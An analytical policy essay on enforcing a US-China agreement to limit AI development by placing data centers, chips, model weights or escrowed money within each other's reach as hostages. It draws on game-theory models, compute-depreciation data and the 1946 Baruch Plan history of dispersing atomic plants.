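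An exposed data center works mainly by binding its owner, who could lose it by breaking the deal. Destroying it would slow the owner down but would not bring the other side any money. Building the data center may also send a useful signal. A government planning a secret sprint would want its best chips at home, so it would give up more by sending them abroad than a government content with the agreed limits would. In Raub's model, a hostage can distinguish reliable partners from unreliable ones only if the reliable ones give up less by providing it. The signal may not last long, because it reveals much less about a government that takes office four years later than about the one that sent the chips.

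Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, tested a game-theoretic model of these ideas on a set of scenarios. The basic game in this research has two players and three moves. The first player decides whether to post a hostage. The second sees that decision and chooses whether to trust the first. If she does, he chooses whether to honor that trust or abuse it, and he loses the hostage if he abuses it. Raub and Keren also covered hostages posted by both players, which is closer to joint custody.

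Raub, summarizing their results and later experiments by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens, reports that people trust and cooperate much more readily when the hostage would compensate them for part of their loss. This slightly weakens the case for joint custody, because a destroyed data center compensates nobody. Raub's model also predicts that compensation should matter more when things can go wrong through nobody's fault, and the closest equivalent for AI is a false alarm. He suggested testing this prediction by varying the chance of bad luck in the laboratory.

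Experiments with students or other volunteers can show that a hostage changes how individuals decide, but they reveal much less about how strongly it would affect governments. The experimenter tells the players what the hostage is worth and decides when one of them has lost it, whereas Washington and Beijing might disagree about both. Players risk small sums or imagine a loss in a written scenario. They don't have generals and chip companies giving them conflicting advice, and winning one round doesn't usually give them military power over the other player. Raub adds that players may respond with trust because posting a hostage seems kind. That impression would probably influence defense ministries less.

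### Applying the tests to AI assets

| Asset | Does the giver value it? | Would the holder gain by keeping it? | Can the holder destroy or withhold it? | Can the giver replace or recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building with power and cooling | Yes | Yes, for its own computing | Yes, by attack | Slowly |
| Ordinary chips | Yes, until they become outdated | Yes, a great deal | Yes, by attack or a switch | Slowly, unless it has spares or can ship them home |
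| Chips that need the giver's key | Yes, until they become outdated | Little, while the lock holds | Yes, by attack or a switch | As for ordinary chips |
| Model weights | Yes, mainly as a secret | Yes, a great deal | It can destroy one copy or publish the model | At once, from a backup |
| Staff | Yes | Perhaps, for what they know | Not by any acceptable means | They could leave before a breach |
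| Money in escrow | Yes, by a known amount | Yes, if it receives the money | Yes, if the escrow agent cooperates | Easily, for a rich state |

Ordinary chips and buildings do well on every test except the holder's temptation to seize them. A captured building has a power connection and a cooling system that can serve other computers, even if the original chips are gone. The chips are even more tempting, at least when China is the holder and the chips are American. Williamson excluded hostages worth more to the holder than to the giver, reasoning that the two sides would gain from trading them, but American export controls block that trade. A top American chip in Mongolia could therefore be worth more to China, which cannot legally buy one, than to the United States, which can order another.

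Chinese chips in Canada would tempt Washington much less, because American companies already have access to better ones. If negotiators counted only chips and had each side place a million within the other's reach, China would have far more reason to seize the American chips than the United States would have to seize the Chinese ones.

Chip factories are like John Marshal's hammer and anvil, because a government with a large supply of new chips can soon replace a data center it loses. China's effort to build its own chip industry would therefore gradually weaken any hostage it gave. Imperial's restriction on Shell suggests a remedy for this: bring new supplies under the same agreement. Plan A does so by putting the production of new chips under joint control. Without such control, each side would have to keep adding to its stake to match the other's factories.

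Chips can also be moved, which makes them less secure as hostages than the building. A government planning to break the deal might first try to ship its best chips home and leave old ones in the racks. Inspectors could catch this before many chips had left by regularly checking serial numbers and running test calculations on a random sample.

### Chips that only their owner can run

A chip makes a better hostage if it won't work without a secret key that the state handing it over keeps at home. This is an inference from Williamson's "ugly daughter" argument, which was about companies and held that a hostage is safer to give when the other side has little use for it.

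Suppose an American data center in Mongolia is worth $10 billion to the United States, and China could get $8 billion of use out of it after capturing it. If the chips ran only with an American key, China might get $1 billion from the building, the electrical equipment and salvaged parts. China could still destroy the site after a breach, and the United States would lose $10 billion. But China would have much less reason to seize the site or to invent a breach as an excuse.

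Schelling mentions a similar device in which one partner carries the gun and the other the ammunition, so neither can do much without the other. In the same way, the chips might be within China's reach while the ability to use them stayed in the United States. The two governments could combine this arrangement with a kill switch like Plan A's, though splitting control between two keys raises its own technical problems.

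The giver's lock would have to resist engineers with physical access to the chips and plenty of time. That is much harder than keeping out remote hackers, but the lock doesn't have to hold forever. If a captor needed three years to defeat it, the chips would be well behind the newest ones by then. The captor might still learn something from taking the chips apart, and any permission already stored at the site would let the chips run until it expired.

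Locking the chips also removes any compensation the holder could have gained by seizing them. The arrangement then resembles the second row in the table of Williamson's results, where the customer loses a hostage that is useless to the supplier. That may be worth accepting to reduce the temptation to seize the chips, but it makes false alarms more wasteful. If China destroyed the data center by mistake, the United States would lose $10 billion and China would have gained nothing to repay it with.

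### Why weights make poor hostages

The weights of a large model might take up 10 terabytes. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 2.2 hours. If the owner limited the site's outgoing connection to one megabit a second, copying them would take about two and a half years, though somebody might still carry them out on a few storage drives.

Threatening to destroy a model's weights doesn't work if their owner has another copy. If the United States keeps a backup in Virginia, China can't deprive Americans of the model by destroying the copy in Mongolia. China could also secretly copy the weights and run them on its own chips, and the United States might never find out, whereas capturing a building is hard to hide.

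China could instead threaten the secrecy of the weights. The United States might give China a sealed copy of its latest model, which China could open or publish if the United States broke the agreement. Schelling gives a similar example of a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

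The sealed copy would be a poor hostage because China would get a frontier model by opening it, and so would have a strong reason to claim a breach or simply to peek. If China published the model instead, terrorists and criminals could use it too, and neither government could take it back. The threat to publish would also fade within a year or so as newer models appeared, unless the United States kept handing over copies of those. Encryption could make peeking harder, but China would still want the contents.

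### Staff and money

Engineers at an exposed site would make it a worse hostage. Schelling observed that the wives and children of American soldiers in Europe may have done more than the soldiers themselves to convince others that the United States could not stay out of a war there. Killing American families who lived beside a data center in Mongolia could likewise start a war, so China would hesitate to attack, and its threat to destroy the machines would be less believable. International law also forbids taking people hostage. The best site is one that a small staff can leave quickly, or that technicians can run mostly from elsewhere.

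Money has the clearest value of any hostage and does the most to compensate the injured side. A neutral escrow agent could hold $20 billion from each government and, after a proven breach, pay the violator's deposit to the other side. Williamson worried that a cash bond like this would tempt the side that stands to receive it to invent a breach. Sending the money to a third country or a charity would remove that temptation, but the injured side would get no compensation. As a compromise for companies, Williamson proposes paying only part of the injured side's loss. He also suggests using knowledgeable arbitrators to settle disputes.

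Losing money in escrow also would not slow down a state's AI program. A government that expected a decisive lead might consider $20 billion a small price, and it could borrow to replace the money. Escrow would therefore work better as a supplement to exposed chips than as a substitute. The chips, locked to their owner, would be the main thing holding each state to the agreement, and a smaller sum in escrow could pay for a wrongly destroyed data center or part of the damage from a real breach.

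## Working out how large the stake must be and building it up

A hostage must be worth more to its giver than what the giver could gain by cheating. In an AI agreement, that gain depends on how much a government values winning a race, how likely it is to win and how dangerous the race would be. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in security processors, Aarne and Petrie (2025) combine these judgments in a simple model. Its inputs are too uncertain for forecasting, but it helps show which of them matter most.

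### What a state gains by cheating

Two rival states have agreed to limit AI development, and each can keep to the limits or secretly break them. Keeping to them is worth 1 to each side, which sets the unit for everything else. If one side catches the other cheating, it drops the limits too, and they race. The state that cheated first can then expect:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

- U(W) is the value of winning the race. If it is 2, winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement.
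- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in disaster for both sides, such as a war or AI that nobody can control.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins. It is close to 0.5 if the other side notices at once, and higher if the cheat can build a long lead in secret.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a disaster. The agreement is stable if the formula comes to less than 1 for both states.

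Aarne and Petrie try a U(W) of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 0.1. Cheating then has an expected value of 1.35 times the chance of winning, so a state gains by cheating only if that chance is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74. They think good verification could expose cheating too quickly for a state to expect a chance that high.

Both inputs are their rough guesses. They estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued having twice the territory and resources twice as much, and near 1 for a state content with its present position. They base P(doom) on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise that figure because an uncontrolled race would be riskier than the average future. The threshold depends heavily on U(W). Setting U(W) to 2 lowers it from 0.74 to 0.56, and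 a modest head start is then enough to make cheating worthwhile.

Their appendix wrongly gives 1/U(W) as the level P(doom) must exceed for cooperation to be stable whatever the odds of winning. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), because a state certain to beat its rival can expect only U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) from cheating. If winning is worth 4 and the risk of disaster is 30 percent, the printed condition is met, since 30 percent is more than 25 percent, but a state sure of beating its rival would still expect 2.8 from cheating. The risk would have to exceed 75 percent to deter it. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. The 0.74 example doesn't depend on the mistake.

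### Adding a hostage

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the only punishment for cheating is the race that follows. Destroying a cheating state's data centers would also cost it the value of the machines and make it less likely to win the race. Both effects are easy to add to the model.

Suppose U(W) is 2, P(doom) is 0.1 and a secret head start gives the cheat a 0.7 chance of winning. Defection is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26, so the agreement is unstable without a hostage. Now suppose the penalty cuts the chance of winning to 0.5 and lowers the cheat's utility by a further 0.3. Defection is then worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.6.

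The cheat might escape the penalty if the other side doesn't notice the breach or doesn't dare to respond. If the cheat expects the penalty with probability *q*, defection yields 1.26 − 0.66*q* on average, which is less than 1 when *q* is above 0.26 ÷ 0.66, or about 39 percent. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Defection pays without the penalty | Defection pays with the penalty | How likely the penalty must be |
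|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 0.60 | Above 39% |
| Winning is worth 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.38 | No penalty needed |
| Winning is worth 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.83 | Above 77% |
| Winning is worth 3 | 1.89 | 1.05 | Even certainty is not enough |
| No risk of disaster | 1.40 | 0.70 | Above 57% |
| 20% risk of disaster | 1.12 | 0.50 | Above 19% |
| Head start gives a 60% chance of winning | 1.08 | 0.60 | Above 17% |
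| Head start gives a 90% chance of winning | 1.62 | 0.60 | Above 61% |
| Penalty costs a further 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 1.26 | 0.30 | Above 27% |
| Penalty doesn't affect the chance of winning | 1.26 | 0.96 | Above 87% |

The value of winning matters most, but inspectors can do the least about it because it exists in the minds of a few leaders. Negotiators have more influence over the cheat's head start. Detecting cheating fast enough to lower the cheat's chance of winning from 70 to 60 percent helps more than doubling the value of the assets at risk.

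The last row can be used to estimate the advantage of data centers over gold as hostages. Suppose the American government values the agreement at $20 trillion and exposes data centers that cost $500 billion. Their cost is 0.025 in the model's units, far less than the 0.26 that cheating would gain. A stake of gold would have to exceed $5.2 trillion, even if the United States were certain to lose it. But if losing the data centers also cut the American chance of winning to 0.5, a 68 percent chance of losing them would be enough to deter cheating. The requirement might be somewhat lower, because the United States would also lose the data centers' output.

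Negotiators should first estimate how much losing the exposed machines would set back a secret program. If the loss would barely slow that program, adding expensive buildings to the stake is unlikely to make the deal work.

### Why the stake shrinks

A stake that is large enough at signing may be too small three years later, even if every machine still works. AI chips seldom wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that one American computing center replaced only 0.36 percent of its Nvidia A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of its newer H100s, though these rates are based on a total of six failed cards. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch.

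Chips lose their place in frontier training much sooner. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at release. The times for the five chip designs behind the median ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years, so two generations of hostage chips would drop out of frontier training during a ten-year treaty.

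Old chips also become cheaper to replace. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, so computing power that cost $10 billion at signing would cost about $2.5 billion five years later. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes a chip's purchase price from what it earns in use, its resale price and the current cost of equivalent computing power. The owner of hostage chips can usually lose no more than their replacement cost, plus the income lost while it waits for new machines. The resale price is a better guide to how tempting the chips are to steal.

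Analysts disagree about how fast old chips lose their commercial value. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy center, points out that where electricity is scarce, a working chip can become nearly worthless because a newer one would earn several times as much from the same power. Fortune (2025) reports that the research firm Alpine Macro thinks fears about depreciation are overstated. Better software and strong demand for running trained models can keep old chips in use. If Alpine Macro is right, destroying an old data center would still hurt its owner's economy, but it might no longer do much to slow an AI race.

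A stake fixed at signing also shrinks as a share of a country's total compute. The computing capacity that chip makers add worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, although Epoch AI sees weak signs of a slowdown. If a country's total stock grew at that pace and it exposed half of its compute at signing but nothing later, the exposed share would fall to about 3 percent in three years. The capacity of the largest AI data center has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a site that holds the record today would have less than a tenth of the record capacity in two years. An agreement could slow this growth, but negotiators would still do better to set the stake as a share of each country's compute than as a number of chips.

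### When better algorithms replace lost chips

A state that loses most of its hardware can still win if it knows how to use the rest much more efficiently. Researchers often measure this with "effective compute," which Epoch AI defines as the amount of training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. A state that loses half its chips but doubles the efficiency of its methods has as much effective compute as before.

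Estimates of how fast methods improve differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists several that cluster around a threefold or fourfold gain per year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a 16-fold or 60-fold gain per year from one set of data, depending on how the results are averaged. The table shows how much lost hardware a secret six-month lead in methods could make up for at each rate.

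| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain from a six-month lead | Lost hardware it could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 42% |
| 4 times | 2 times | 50% |
| 16 times | 4 times | 75% |
| 60 times | 7.7 times | 87% |

The higher rates probably overstate the danger. MIRI's figures track how efficiently developers can reach a level of ability that somebody may already have reached, which is easier than inventing something new. The danger also depends only on the gap between the two rivals, so publishing research methods, as Plan A would require, reduces the lead either side can keep secret.

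A lead in methods may also be worth less once the hardware is gone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that makes a very large run four times as efficient makes a small one only 1.1 times as efficient. A state that had developed its best methods for huge data centers could lose part of their benefit if it lost those data centers.

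Recent data suggest that AI progress has sped up, but they don't settle how much of it would survive the loss of hardware. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any specialized training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

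The hostages are holding their value if larger training runs caused the acceleration, because models are then becoming more dependent on big data centers, but they are losing value if better methods caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, suggests that both contributed, with OpenAI fixing its pretraining problems, applying two years of accumulated research at once and then scaling up. The recent rate would then be a poor guide to the next few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also passes on a concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. He doubts this, though he notes that there was little test data, and he still expects progress to keep accelerating.

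Such measures might still help governments decide when to increase the stake. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released OpenAI's figures, Pachocki (2026) proposed using pretraining loss to inform shared safety standards. A limit based on loss would catch improvements in methods that a count of chips would miss. Two governments could agree to expose more compute each time their companies' models crossed a certain loss level. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, Kaplan (2026) warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A state could make a dangerous advance at that stage without changing the pretraining loss.

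Even a stake that kept its full value could become too small if the prize grew. Suppose more capable AI raised the value of winning from 2 to 2.5. To keep the required probability of punishment at 39 percent, the further loss from the penalty would have to rise from 0.3 to about 1.0. The increase is so steep because the gain from cheating is a small difference between two large numbers, so it more than doubles when the prize grows by a quarter. The prize might not grow, however, because U(W) measures the value of winning relative to keeping the agreement, and better AI would make the agreement more valuable too. That is a good reason to let both countries enjoy the benefits of AI while the limits are in force.

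### Building up the stake in installments

Neither government will want to expose its data centers first. If the United States put 1,000 units of compute within China's reach and China then exposed nothing, China would gain leverage over the United States. The two sides can reduce this risk by moving in ten matched installments of 100 units. Each side matches the other's last installment and stops if the other stops, so neither ever has more than 100 unmatched units exposed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses tit-for-tat investment.

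A stake built up in small installments may be too small at first to deter anyone. In the starting case, if both effects of the penalty grow in proportion to the stake, half the stake deters only when the chance of punishment is above 79 percent. With less than 39 percent of the stake in place, even punishment that is sure to follow is too weak to deter.

Until then, the agreement must rely on inspections, as Plan A's would in its first months. If inspections limit a cheat's chance of winning to 55 percent, defection in the starting case yields 0.99 and no hostage is needed. Governments should therefore begin counting chips and watching factories before they build anything within each other's reach. They could then raise the permitted level of AI only as the exposed share grew, so that the temptation to cheat never greatly exceeded the penalty.

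The American *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) also put oversight first. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and the plants that could turn it into bombs. The Authority's first job would be to get control of raw materials, which would require a geological survey and access to other countries' territory. Its charter might forbid it to start certain other work until it had certified that it controlled the raw materials.

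The United States would give up its advantages in stages. Nations would negotiate a timetable for handing over its uranium supplies, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and the bombs themselves. The United States would give the United Nations some theoretical information at the start, more when the Authority began operating, and the secrets of weapons research only if and when the Authority took up that work. According to the report, early disclosure might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no time at all, while releasing information too cautiously could prevent the Authority from ever coming into being.

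The schedule protected the United States well. American plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan collapsed. This was a sensible way to win over the leading power, but it required the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, to open its territory to surveyors while its rival kept a working arsenal. Moscow never accepted the version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations.

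The authors thought the order and timing of these American handovers could decide whether nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once it was running. In an AI agreement built on hostages, the schedule would affect whether the agreement worked, because a slow one would leave the stake too small for years, during which a state might do better to cheat than to wait.

An AI timetable should also put irreversible steps near the end. One is publishing research, which Plan A requires. Washington would find publication easier to accept after China had put a substantial stake at risk, though waiting would give both sides more time to build a secret lead.

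### When the leader has more to lose

The United States and China would start with very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

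Matching installments chip for chip would therefore put very different burdens on the two countries. If the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, and each stakes 10, China has staked everything. If each then destroyed the other's stake, the United States would have 62 units left and China none. If each staked half instead, they would have 36 and 5 left, and the American lead would still be about seven to one. Matching by share is fairer to China, but the United States would have to put about seven times as much compute at risk as China.

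The state leading the race may not want to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning could still find it worthwhile to join. With the values in their example it wouldn't, because racing would have an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for the agreement. It would join if it put the risk of disaster above about 17 percent, or if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement 8 percent more valuable to it. Aarne and Petrie mention such concessions as a way to bring in a reluctant leader.

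However, concessions make the agreement less valuable to the follower, which gives it more reason to cheat. In the next example, winning is worth 2 and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, so it refuses an equal deal worth 1 to each side. An uneven deal that gives the leader 1.5 and the follower 0.5 is better for both than racing.

| | Leader | Follower |
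|---|---|---|
| Open race, with chances of 80% and 20% | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Keeping the uneven deal | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheating, which raises the chance of winning to 90% or 40% | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| Cheating and paying the penalty | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| How likely the penalty must be | Above 18% | Above 48% |

In both columns, the penalty lowers the cheat's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The leader also loses a further 0.3, and the follower only 0.1 because it has fewer machines to lose. The follower is harder to deter, even though it is much less likely to win. If it could stake another 0.2 in some other form, such as money in escrow, the probability of punishment needed to deter it would fall from 48 to 33 percent. Raising the follower's payoff from the deal from 0.5 to 0.6 would instead lower that probability to 26 percent. But if the total were unchanged, the leader would get 1.4, which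 is less than the 1.44 it expects from racing, so it would reject the deal.

These numbers leave very little room for a bargain. But if both governments thought a race carried a 30 percent risk of disaster, the leader could expect only 1.12 from racing and would accept a deal much closer to equality. Convincing American leaders that a race is dangerous may therefore help the agreement as much as enlarging the Chinese stake.

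### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as equal to catastrophe, since a state would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. Giving defeat a higher value makes racing more attractive. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the threshold in their original example would fall from 0.74 to 0.65. In the starting case with a hostage, the required probability of punishment would rise from 39 to 63 percent. A government that expected defeat by its rival to be fairly tolerable would be harder to hold to the agreement.

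States in the model also choose only between keeping the agreement and breaking it in secret. A real government could attack its rival's data centers before either had cheated. It might do so if it expected to fall behind, or if it feared that the next installment would leave it too exposed to act later. A timetable that looks balanced from year to year could still be unbalanced for a month if one side's new data center is running and the other's is late.

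A third country could gain from a fight between the other two. Suppose that after the exchange of penalties, the cheat's chance of winning dropped to 40 percent instead of 50 because a third country with undamaged data centers had joined the race. In the starting case, a 31 percent chance of punishment would then be enough to deter cheating. But punishing the cheat would also help the third country, so the punishing state might hesitate.

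Finally, people within a state may value the stake differently. The president who decides whether to cheat may leave office before the penalty takes effect, and companies own most of the American machines. If the US government promised to compensate these companies for losses in Mongolia, they would have little reason to lobby for keeping the agreement. Without that promise, they might refuse to build there, or charge so much for the risk that the stake never reached the agreed size.

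## Siting facilities so that seizure does not pay

A stake of the right size is little use if the state that hosts the machines can keep them. No international body could stop American soldiers from seizing a shared data center in Texas, or Chinese soldiers from seizing one in Inner Mongolia. One answer is to spread the sites among many countries, as American consultants proposed for atomic plants in 1946.

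### The argument of 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that the Atomic Development Authority it proposed could not defend its plants against "the overwhelming power of the nation" around them, and that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token.

The consultants relied on the plants in other countries for protection. If the Soviet Union seized the reactors on its territory, the United States and others would still have similar reactors on theirs, so the seizure would not necessarily put them at a disadvantage. The consultants thought the Authority's charter would probably have to specify this distribution of plants, which was meant to protect nations even if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

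Other measures would slow a state's efforts to make bombs with a seized plant. Engineers would choose the least dangerous designs, keep stocks of bomb material small, and where possible "denature" the material by mixing in another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Everyone would know about the seizure from the start, because it would be an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal."

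*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) describes a scenario that one of the group imagined, in which the ruler of Ruritania sends soldiers to remove the Authority's staff and take over an atomic plant. The other members get no satisfactory explanation and go to war with conventional weapons, and their bombers attack the plant first.

The other states could also arm themselves. The consultants wrote that after a breakdown the United States would have time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities." They evidently expected Washington to respond to a seizure by seizing the plants on its own soil. An arms race could still restart under balanced siting, but the competitors would start with similar plants.

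The warning would be clear because only the Authority could legally mine uranium or run a production reactor. The consultants thought it far easier to detect an illegal operation than to tell whether a legal one had an illegal purpose.

Putting security first had an economic cost. Production reactors give off a lot of heat that can generate electricity, but which countries got them would depend on strategic balance. Each host could choose the location within its borders and would receive the power. Countries might bid for the safer plants that ran on denatured fuel. An AI agreement could similarly site the largest data centers according to a strategic plan and leave small ones to ordinary commercial choice.

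According to lecture slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), one of the plan's key ideas is that dispersing dangerous plants could deter atomic war. Dispersal would do this mainly by ensuring that a state gained no advantage over its rivals by seizing its plants. But the state would also lose nothing it already had unless those rivals chose to attack.

### How the plan changed and why it failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch revised it before presenting it. Wu writes that Dean Acheson, David Lilienthal and others in their groups admitted that their version was only a warning device, but unanimously opposed adding penalties, which they considered unworkable. Baruch insisted on "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that the great powers could not veto. He also replaced international ownership of the mines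 with looser forms of control.

Baruch thought the plan would give no more warning than "3 months to a year." His proposal, as relayed to the Australian government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, said that a state might produce a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch was estimating the time to a first bomb, while the consultants were estimating the time to an arsenal large enough to matter in a war.

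Critics thought the dispute over the veto was irrelevant. Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if any nation broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

The siting principle remained after Baruch's changes. In September 1947, the UN's atomic energy commission recommended that the treaty itself, rather than the new agency, set the rules for distributing plants and stockpiles, because these decisions affected world security. The rules were meant to ensure that no seizure would bring a military advantage.

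American officials had also wanted to limit the agency's power over siting. The U.S. Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation to the Atomic Energy Commission* (1946) record a discussion that August between Baruch's team and senior officers. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's advisers, suggested that the Authority might need approval for its locations from the Military Staff Committee, a UN body of officers from the five permanent members of the Security Council. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted to require approval mainly for large plants. Admiral Turner expected little difficulty, because the five were also the chief industrial powers and would naturally get the plants. Eberstadt replied that less developed countries would press for their own power plants.

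In early 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had raised a more basic problem with a proposal to keep a pool of atomic weapons under the Security Council. The Council had no inviolable territory of its own, and countries were unlikely to agree on a single custodian. Dividing the bombs among several countries would give each of them "ready-made surprise weapons." This objection is weaker against reactors, which take months to yield even one bomb, but working AI chips are more like the ready-made bombs.

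The Soviets objected more to who would own and inspect the plants than to where they would be built. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. Balanced siting would have made this objection stronger by putting foreign-run plants on Soviet soil. One of Gromyko's scientific advisers expected that any international authority running the plants would in reality be American.

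Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that inspectors would reveal targets. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American planners in the late 1940s had great difficulty choosing what to bomb because they knew so little about where Soviet facilities were. An internationally owned reactor would have had a known location. Large data centers are hard to hide anyway, so a government would give up less secrecy by accepting one under joint custody.

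The negotiations probably had little chance of success wherever the plants were to be sited. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. In December 1946 the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from being adopted. Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* notes that the Soviet Union also rejected the majority's report of September 1947. A year later, Soviet negotiators had instructions to treat national quotas for atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined," meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The failure is therefore weak evidence against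 dispersing plants, which nobody tried.

### Three ways to place twelve sites

Suppose an AI agreement covers 12 data centers of equal capacity. The parties could put them all in one country. They could put four in each of three blocs, led by the United States, China and a group of other countries. Or they could put six American sites within China's reach and six Chinese sites within American reach. The table shows what each party would hold immediately after a seizure.

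| Location of the 12 sites | Who seizes | The seizing side holds | The others hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one country | The host | 12 | 0 |
| Four in each of three blocs | Any one bloc | 4 | 8 |
| Six of each side's within the rival's reach | China, taking the American six | 12 (six captured and six of its own) | 0 |

In the last case, China's own six sites are still exposed, so the United States can capture or destroy them. Capturing them leaves each side with six sites, while destroying them leaves China with six working sites and the United States with none.

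The starting case of Aarne and Petrie's model, in which racing is worth 1.8 times the chance of winning, gives a rough measure of the temptation to seize. A country that held all 12 sites might put its chance of winning at 90 percent, which would make seizure worth 1.62, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If a seizure led to a race between three equal blocs, each would have a one-in-three chance of winning and could expect only 0.6. But if the third bloc sided with the United States, the two would hold eight sites against China's four. A two-thirds chance of winning would be worth 1.2, less whatever Washington had to share with its partner.

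Balanced siting makes an open seizure pointless, but it doesn't penalize one. If a state seizes the four sites on its territory, its own air defenses protect them, and a rival can destroy them only by attacking that state's homeland. Balanced siting also does little to prevent secret cheating, because a state that trains a forbidden model on hidden chips doesn't need to seize anything.

Under reciprocal siting, a state that breaks the agreement risks losing its data centers. The United States, for example, would have to defend six data centers close to China and far from most of its own forces, and it would probably lose them. But the sites are still valuable, and they are near the state most likely to want them. If the chips work for whoever holds them, each side gains more by capturing the other's sites than by destroying them, so its generals have a reason to plan invasions of the host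 countries.

An agreement could combine the two approaches. If the United States split its six exposed sites evenly among three host countries, an invasion of one host would capture only two of them, while all six could stay within range of Chinese missiles. The United States would, however, have to persuade three governments and rely on three electricity grids.

Neither approach is reliable if most compute stays outside the agreement. Suppose the United States has another 20 sites of the same size at home and China has another three. If every bloc seized its four shared sites, the United States would have 24, China seven and the third bloc four. Even putting all 12 shared sites in China would leave the United States ahead, 20 to 15. The 1946 plan would eventually have avoided this problem, because the Authority was to own every dangerous plant. Negotiators who want a balance of AI facilities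 would have to count home data centers and bring most of them under the agreement.

### How much warning a seizure would give

The atomic analogy is weakest on timing. A seized reactor would produce material for weapons slowly, but a seized data center could be useful on the first day. If it already held the weights of a finished model and its chips ran without restrictions, whoever seized it might be using that model within hours.

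Training a new model would take longer, and balanced siting helps here. Suppose a country that had seized all 12 sites could finish a training run in a month. A bloc with only four would need three months, while the other two blocs could do the same run in six weeks by pooling their eight sites. They could spend six weeks negotiating and still finish at the same time as the state that started the crisis. The real margin would be smaller, because distant data centers lose time exchanging data.

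Unlike reactors, chips can also be trucked away. A current rack of 72 top Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes. If each truck carried ten racks, about 140 truckloads would empty a data center of 100,000 chips. The bombers in the Ruritania story knew where the plant was, but a government that took a month to decide on a strike might bomb an empty building. The captor would still need another building with enough power and cooling, so inspectors should look for spare capacity nearby before a site opens.

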